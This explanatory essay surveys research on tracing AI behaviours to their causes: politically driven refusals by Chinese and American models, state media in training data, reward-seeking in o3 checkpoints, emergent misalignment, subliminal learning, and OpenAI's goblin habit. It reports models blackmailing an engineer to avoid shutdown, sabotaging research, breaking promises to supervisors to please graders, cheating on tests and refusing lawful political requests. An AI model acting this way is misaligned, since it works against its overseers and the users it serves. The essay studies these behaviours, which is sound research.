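*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. It first compared harmful political requests with non-political requests of similar severity. The refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this could easily be chance. With four models from each country, the labels "Chinese" and "American" can be assigned in 70 ways, and about 17 of them give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate fell to −0.9 points.

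An experiment by Liu and colleagues gave clearer results. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that the models refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
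|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Setting a request in China instead of abroad raised the refusal rate by 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 points for the American models, a difference of 39 points. General caution is a poor explanation for this result, because a generally cautious model would refuse many requests about every country. In one example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

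The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help people organize (60%) than when it merely expressed an opinion (33%). The refusal rate rose by 30 percentage points even when the proposed activity supported the government. Some of this increase could be a reaction to organizing in general, but the rate rose by only 8 points for comparable activities without political content. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

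Chinese law alone cannot easily explain all such behavior, because American models have a higher refusal rate for China. Fortune (2026) reports similar evidence from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Testing from Australia, the board gave ten commercial models identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five more permissive ones. American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive countries' rules applied to users elsewhere.

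### Text written or selected by governments

The best evidence that pretraining text can produce political differences comes from controlled retraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 2, an American model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained each copy of it further on one of three collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English.

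Scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. Training on the web text also made answers somewhat more favorable overall, so some of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general.

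Commercial developers probably train on such articles without seeking them out. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, for long passages that matched state-scripted or state-selected news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those searched, and in as many as 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the text. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they had seen it in training.

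Web data in other languages may draw even more on official sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

American models' answers fit this explanation. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants choose the one more favorable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was not about China. Using an automated judge, the researchers found the same tendency in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, and they later replicated the result with newer models.

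A company in California has no obvious reason to want its model to praise the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. The difference could instead come from the text available in each language, though Chinese-language writing may be more favorable to China even where the state has not shaped it. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favorable to the government when asked in the local language than in English. This correlation alone is not enough to establish the cause, and commercial models may be trained very differently from the model in the Llama experiment.

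### Does the language of the question matter?

Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese, but that this difference was much smaller than the one between models from China and other models. This suggests that pretraining text doesn't explain everything, because if it did, Chinese models should become much more like American ones when people ask in English. But language had a large effect on Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English in CAISI's results.

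Two tests of public chatbots found that the language of the question had almost no effect. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims in 2025 and reported that they behaved nearly identically in English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, in which questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. The tests used different models and scored different behavior, so they don't necessarily contradict the results for Kimi.

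Liu and colleagues show that the results depend on how answers are scored. The gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. But the share of answers that deflected the request, for example by recommending official channels, rose from 2% in English to 23% in Chinese, so counting only refusals could overstate the models' willingness to help Chinese speakers. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

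Comparing a model's answers across languages cannot cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese articles also affected the model's answers in English, so similar behavior in both languages does not rule out pretraining text as a cause. A developer can also post-train a model more thoroughly in one language than in another. NewsGuard's evidence therefore does not establish its conclusion that promoting Beijing's narratives is built into the models' design.

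### Base models and post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version holds the pretraining text fixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this with Qwen. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The models also matched on other topics, but not on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure found no such difference between an American pair of Llama 2 models, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always have this effect.

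This suggests that post-training is a source of Qwen's behavior on these questions. But a difference in internal activity is not itself a refusal. The comparison also doesn't show that Alibaba deliberately trained the model to treat these questions differently, since an unintended effect of post-training could look the same.

A second comparison is between two DeepSeek models. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, which had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. But the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would look less restrictive on this set. A fair comparison would also need prompts selected without looking at R1's answers. Nearly all of V3's censored responses were stock answers favorable to China, and only 48 were outright refusals, so counting refusals would again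 miss most of the censorship.

### Filters outside the model

A company can also block an answer without changing the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite R1's responses on subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. People who run the downloaded weights on their own computers avoid these filters, but the model still refuses some political questions, and independent groups had to retrain it on factual answers to reduce those refusals. R1's behavior also persists across languages and carries over to smaller models trained to imitate it, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites as further evidence that the behavior is partly in the weights.

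Some evasion is visible in R1's output. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's official programming interface. Only 12 produced an error or an empty response. But in 11.1% of the valid responses, the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords even though they had appeared in the model's written reasoning. An answer can omit a keyword by using other words, so this figure suggests suppression but is not a count of it.

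Most studies of hosted models cannot distinguish these mechanisms. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's content filter as refusals, so some of the refusals they reported for Chinese models may have come from the filter rather than the language model. Pan and Xu tested models through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps. When they tested consumer services manually, they also saw whole conversations disappear. CAISI instead evaluated GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers, and warned that tests through the developer's interface might give different results.

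A better design would send the same questions to downloaded copies of the base and post-trained models and to the hosted service. If only the service blocked a question, a filter would be the likely cause. If the post-trained model also refused but the base model continued the text with an accurate account, post-training would be the better explanation. This design would require developers to release both sets of weights and testers to confirm that the service runs the same version.

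### Do models from one developer make the same mistakes?

Politics is a special case because companies and governments care about the answers. Ordinary mistakes provide a different test of whether related models behave alike. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong:

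$$A = \frac{\text{questions on which both models chose the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions on which both models were wrong}}.$$

Leaving out correct answers prevents two accurate models from looking similar merely because both are usually right. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers independently and at random would agree a third of the time.

Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even though the measure excludes the questions they got right. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes are becoming more alike.

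Two models can make the same mistake without a shared cause in training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If the three wrong options on a question attracted 70%, 20% and 10% of all errors, two independent models that both answered wrongly would agree 54% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Models from the same developer also share text, methods and staff, so the effect of a common developer can't be attributed to any one of these, a problem that also complicates comparisons between countries. Kim and colleagues' result concerns companies, so it doesn't show that models from two unrelated Chinese developers make more similar mistakes than models from a Chinese and an American developer.

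Training data can also include text generated by models from other countries. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it did not include these intentionally. A Chinese model may share some habits with an American one because it learned from the American model's writing.

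Even political behavior doesn't always differ by a model's country of origin. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested whether models preferred to escalate when presented with more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but its preferences resembled those of Google's Gemini, a small Llama model and the Chinese model Qwen2.

### When the developer intends the difference

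A face recognition company has no reason to want its software to mistake one Korean person for another, so high false match rates are an unwanted result of its choices. The developer's country is useful mainly as a clue to the data and methods that produced those errors. With language models, the company may have wanted the difference in behavior, or the law may have required it, so the developer's country can reflect a deliberate choice as well as the text used in training.

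Pan and Xu explain that China's measures, in force since August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia.

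Companies can comply with the law by changing training data, post-training or filters, so the law does not compete with these as an explanation. The rules cover the lawfulness of training data, content screening and model retraining. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, Chinese regulators reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved software that blocks sensitive content. Even if an experiment showed that a difference came entirely from pretraining text, the government might still be the reason the developer chose that text.

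The timing offers some evidence that the law influenced refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, was the only one released before the measures took effect. But this is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu state that they have not established that regulation caused the refusals.

A deliberate policy can have unintended effects. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. In Liu's experiment, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests to write government criticism that would not help anyone organize. When asked to label such criticism instead of writing it, three of the four models classified it correctly about 95% of the time, so an inability to distinguish it from help with organizing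 does not explain their refusals. Developers may have made the restrictions broad because allowing a forbidden answer has worse consequences for them than refusing a harmless request. The breadth could also come from safety training on other topics or from the pretraining text.

American companies also shape their models' political behavior. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic. American developers' models refused 23% of the requests about China but none of the same requests about a foreign democracy, a difference that Chinese rules do not explain. The developers may have wanted extra caution where political organizing can put people in danger, or the models may have learned the association from their training data. Both explanations fit the refusal rates, so the rates cannot show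 whether anyone intended them.

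## How can an unwanted behavior in a large model be traced to its cause?

The developer of a language model has the training data and copies of the model saved at different stages, and it can train another version. Outsiders can do much of the same investigation if the developer publishes enough. Starting with the cheapest checks makes sense because they can rule out some explanations before anyone pays for a new training run.

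| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the test | Whether the result depends on the wording, the scenario or the scoring | Why the model behaves this way | More test runs |
| Compare developers | Whether the behavior is widespread or peculiar to one company | Which difference between the companies matters | Access to several finished models |
| Compare checkpoints | When in training the behavior appeared | Which part of that stage produced it | Saved copies of the model, and tests of each |
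| Estimate data attribution | Which examples probably made the behavior more likely | Whether the behavior would vanish without them | The training data, the weights and heavy computation |
| Retrain with one change | Whether the changed factor affects the behavior in that setup | Whether it does so in a much larger model | Anything from a short fine-tuning run to a new pretraining run |

### Is it the model or the test?

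In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had a random name. The rate was still quite high with the name Claude, so the name does not fully explain the behavior, but a result from only one version of the story would have been misleading.

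A low rate can be misleading too, because a model may recognize a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that chose what users wanted because it expected the test's graders to reward that choice.

The scoring method can also make a model appear to have changed. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) applies different scorers to the same answers from models trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, so any difference between the results must come from the scorers. The paper also cites earlier research in which reinforcement learning improved a model's chance of solving a problem on the first try, but the version without that training solved more problems when it had many attempts.

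A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set with probability 0.1 per attempt, while the trained model solves half of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. On the first attempt, the trained model solves 45% of the problems and the base model 10%. With 50 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only 50%, while the base model solves more than 99%. Whether training added an ability or removed one depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

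Comparing models from different developers, as the tests of Chinese and American models did, also takes little effort. The blackmail appeared in models from across the industry, so something specific to Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole cause. But these companies all train on large amounts of web text and use similar post-training methods, and testing the finished models can't separate the effects of the data from those of the methods.

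### When in training did the behavior appear?

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. If a behavior is rare in one checkpoint and common in a later one, the training between them probably produced it. Both checkpoints share the same developer, architecture and earlier training. But the later one has had more training, usually on new data and with a new objective, and any of these differences could be the cause.

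Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, used checkpoints to study reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's answers. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts the grader will reward, even when users or the developer want something else. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one.

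The difference is sometimes visible in a model's written reasoning. Two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal this, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Someone who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss some cases.

The researchers instead changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint (that is, trained it a little further) on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style in a share $R_1$ of its programs and the second in a share $R_2$, the measure of reward-seeking is

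$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a style is already very common or very rare.

An earlier version of the method failed because its documents covered only one party's wishes, and models guessed that everyone else shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style favored by fictional European regulations because it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. Giving the two parties opposite preferences solved this problem. In a test with short Python tasks, the revised method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

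The researchers then applied the method to honesty. They tested whether a model would break an explicit promise to a supervisor in order to complete a task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differed between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Results from 14 coding tests are evidence against the explanation that the late checkpoint was just more responsive to anything in its training documents. In those tests, the model generally sided with the grader more often as the run went on, while results for pairs without a grader, such as users against the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

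This is good evidence that the model became more sensitive to graders during this run, which included no safety training, but it doesn't establish which part of the training was responsible. The late checkpoint had also been trained for longer and may have had a clearer concept of a grader. In a separate experiment that bears more directly on the cause, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

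Outsiders can attempt the same comparison only if a developer publishes checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In December 2026 a course participant, vigji (2026), reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect seen in o3 did not replicate in Olmo 3. This is evidence against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo and o3 differ in many ways.

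### Which training examples contributed?

Checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared during training without identifying the examples that caused it. Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The best-known method uses influence functions. These estimate how the model would change if one more example were added to the training set (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*).

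Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let the minimum move accordingly. If $f$ measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular unwanted answer, the influence of $z$ is

$$I_f(z) = \left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

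The last factor is the direction in weight space in which the example's own loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse allows larger movements in directions where the loss is flat. The first factor converts weight changes into a change in the behavior. Removing $z$ corresponds to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect is $-I_f(z)/n$.

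For example, suppose a model has one weight and predicts the same number $\theta$ every time. Its loss on an example $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, and its training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so its influence on the prediction is 6. The formula predicts that removing this example will lower the prediction by $6/4 = 1.5$, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The formula gets the direction right but predicts only three-quarters of the change, because it extrapolates from a tiny change. With 1,000 examples, it would underestimate the change by only 0.1%.

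In a large language model, the matrix is the main obstacle. It has one row and one column per weight, so a model with 52 billion weights has a matrix with about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues handled a model of that size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each.

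They found that larger models drew on more abstractly related examples, including some in other languages, and that an example's influence fell to almost zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. So a passage that gives a person's name before a description may matter for a prompt in that order but hardly at all for one that begins with the description.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the matrix and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum, as the formula assumes. Their third reason is that a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in behavior, a problem that better computation would not remove.

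Repeated training examples are also hard to identify as a cause. If 500 web pages contain the same false claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page receives a tiny score. Removing all of them could eliminate the claim from the model's answers, an effect much larger than the sum of the 500 scores. A developer who inspects only the ten highest-scoring examples could miss the cause.

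MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, differentiates through the steps of the training run, so unlike some older methods, it does not have to assume that training ended at a minimum. But this requires replaying the run, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models.

OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute in 2025, searches the published training text of the institute's OLMo models for passages that appear word for word in an answer. It is fast enough for ordinary users and can show where a phrase may have come from. But a match doesn't show how much a passage influenced the answer, since the model might have written the same sentence without it, and a tendency such as reward-seeking may leave no phrase to search for. The greater benefit of fully open models is that researchers can test a suspicion by removing the suspected text and retraining from a published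 checkpoint.

### Retraining with different text

Retraining comes closest to showing what caused a behavior. In a simple example from Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic researchers who suspect one reinforcement learning environment (a type of task with its own grader) train a model with and without it. Testing the influence of pretraining text takes more computation, because it requires training a model from the beginning.

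In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about topics that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and they resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt. So the removed documents were necessary for these models to have the knowledge, but not for them to reason about it.

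Knowledge and behavior may depend on text in different ways. A model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory protocol it has never seen, but it might learn to deceive people from novels, news reports or a badly designed reward. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how an AI behaves by training models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about aligned AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

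The experiment supports the worry that science fiction about hostile machines could make a model more hostile. But the researchers added documents deliberately, and the size of the effect in a commercial model depends on how much such text was in its training data and how thoroughly its developer post-trained it.

### Effects that the text does not mention

In these experiments the text and the behavior had the same subject, but the two can differ. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Researchers call this broad misbehavior after narrow training emergent misalignment.

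The researchers also trained a version on data in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior did not appear, even though the code was insecure in both cases. The misbehavior therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code, not on the code alone. A search of the training data for hostile remarks about humans would have found none.

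Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the starting model also matters. The model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterward. They also tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, but found no strong example of one that taught the task equally well without the broad misbehavior.

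Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, depends even more on the starting model. In their experiments, they told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained only on the teacher's numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

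The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same weights, or nearly the same. This is probably because the teacher's instruction slightly shifts many of its outputs, including the numbers it generates. When a student with the same weights learns to reproduce those shifts, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. Training a model with different weights on the same numbers changes it differently. The numbers can therefore cause a love of cats in one model but not in another, and nobody could detect the danger by reading them.

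The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* traces the effect in open models to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The student also may not end up with the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits competed. When the teacher favored vermilion, the student's preferences for red and scarlet eventually grew more than its preference for vermilion.

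### Reinforcement learning makes its own data

In supervised training, a developer can keep the examples fixed and change the objective, as researchers did with face recognition. This is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples. It produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then produces the next answers, so changing the reward also changes the data. Starting with a different model changes the data too, even if the reward stays the same.

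Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this selection with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average frequency $T$ of the trait is then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

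the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. This is the selection part of the Price equation, which George Price developed to describe how natural selection changes a population. A second term covers cases in which the trait score of the same answer changes from one step to the next, which can happen with traits measured inside the network.

Training can make a trait more common even when the reward does not depend on it, if the trait appears more often in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and flattery appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40% overall. The reward depends only on correctness, and one training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The new frequency of flattery is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.6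 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, or 44%.

The first test of the idea used an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward rule stayed the same, and only the trait's starting frequency and its correlation with good answers varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no answer showed the trait, training could not produce it.

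The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the version, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that copies them gets nearly as much reward as one that calculates. The researchers measured how far changing a wrong suggestion moved the model's answers toward it. The equation's estimate closely matched the change in this measure over 100 training steps.

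The match confirms that the estimates work, but the equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the covariance. The arithmetic experiment kept the reward rule the same in every version and varied the accuracy of the suggestions, so any systematic difference between the versions came from the prompts. In another run, the same covariance could come from a careless grader. The equation helps locate the steps at which a trait spread, but explaining why it spread still requires a controlled change.

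Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues have a similar aim in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more common.

One such pressure could come from varied training tasks, which the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests make reward-seeking more likely. A model can do well on a task either by learning skills specific to it or by reasoning about what the grader rewards. If reasoning about graders carries over between tasks better than the specific skills do, every new kind of task reinforces it. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. The argument assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that the two routes to high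 reward don't help each other, which its author considers unrealistic. A reader of the essay also objected that arithmetic generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore also strengthen general skills that developers want.

The Olmo result is inconclusive because it compares one model before and after training without varying the diversity of the tasks. A better test would train copies of the same model with equal compute, some on few kinds of task and others on many, then repeat Højmark and colleagues' measurement on each. The starting model would have to be the same because *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's initial tendencies affect what reinforcement learning produces.

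### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause of a harmless habit, the increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its models' metaphors. After complaints about the style of GPT-5.1, researchers counted words and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Such counts can mislead, since most uses of "frog", another word they checked, were legitimate.

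The next clue came with GPT-5.4, when ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Responses with that personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the habit grew from one model to the next.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same reinforcement learning task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to the answers with those words, though no one had intended it to. In terms of the Price equation, the trait and the reward varied together.

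The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also found many examples with goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This suggested a loop in which the reward favored a playful style, some playful answers mentioned goblins, and those answers became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

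There is strong evidence that the reward contributed, because the researchers compared answers to the same tasks and found a bias in the score itself. How the habit spread is less certain, because goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions could have risen together due to something else in training. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so the fix does not separate the effects of the two changes. A clean test would have been to train one copy without the reward, another without the goblin examples and a third without either, but this would have taken a lot of computing.

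GPT-5.5 learned the habit at least partly from examples, many of which an earlier model had probably written under a biased reward. Whether the data or the objective caused the habit therefore depends partly on how far back one traces it.

### A remedy need not remove the cause

Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. Its training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, other parts of training might have generalized badly, or its safety training might have had gaps that left the model with tendencies from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of the training in good behavior was ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. They suggest that the model, in this unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved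 as AI characters in stories often do.

Much of their evidence comes from remedies. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI characters lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because such stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as a larger margin in a loss function can help a group of faces that was rare in the training data.

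Kutasov and colleagues also argue that the rewards were not the source, because misalignment fell during reinforcement learning even in the model without the documents. But this experiment used environments aimed at harmlessness, the kind most likely to reduce the problem, so the result is weak evidence about environments that teach programming or other skills. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that the behavior was already common in experimental models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not this reinforcement learning.

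The most informative experiments compare several remedies. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
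| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation had little effect unless the answers explained the reasons for that behavior well. Training on conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as training on the best set of dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in those conversations.

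Despite the equal scores, the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such dilemmas in its training. Training on situations like the test had largely removed the misbehavior that the test could detect, which made the test less useful for finding out whether the underlying problem remained.

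A remedy can work on a different part of training from the one that caused the problem. If a model learned to blackmail from fiction, rewarding harmless behavior can suppress the blackmail even if the fiction stays in the training data. If a reward taught a model to mention goblins often, filtering the training examples can weaken the habit. OpenAI also used an instruction in GPT-5.5's prompt, which changed neither the data nor the objective, and the habit could return when a user removed the instruction.

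The cause still affects how long a remedy lasts. If OpenAI had filtered the goblins out of its examples but kept the biased reward, the next round of reinforcement learning could have produced more of them. Removing only the reward would have left later models to keep learning the habit from the examples. When there is a feedback loop, a developer may have to fix both the reward and the examples.

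Developers therefore need to test a remedy in situations that differ from those used in training. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested models in a wider range of simulated workplaces and still found concerning behavior.

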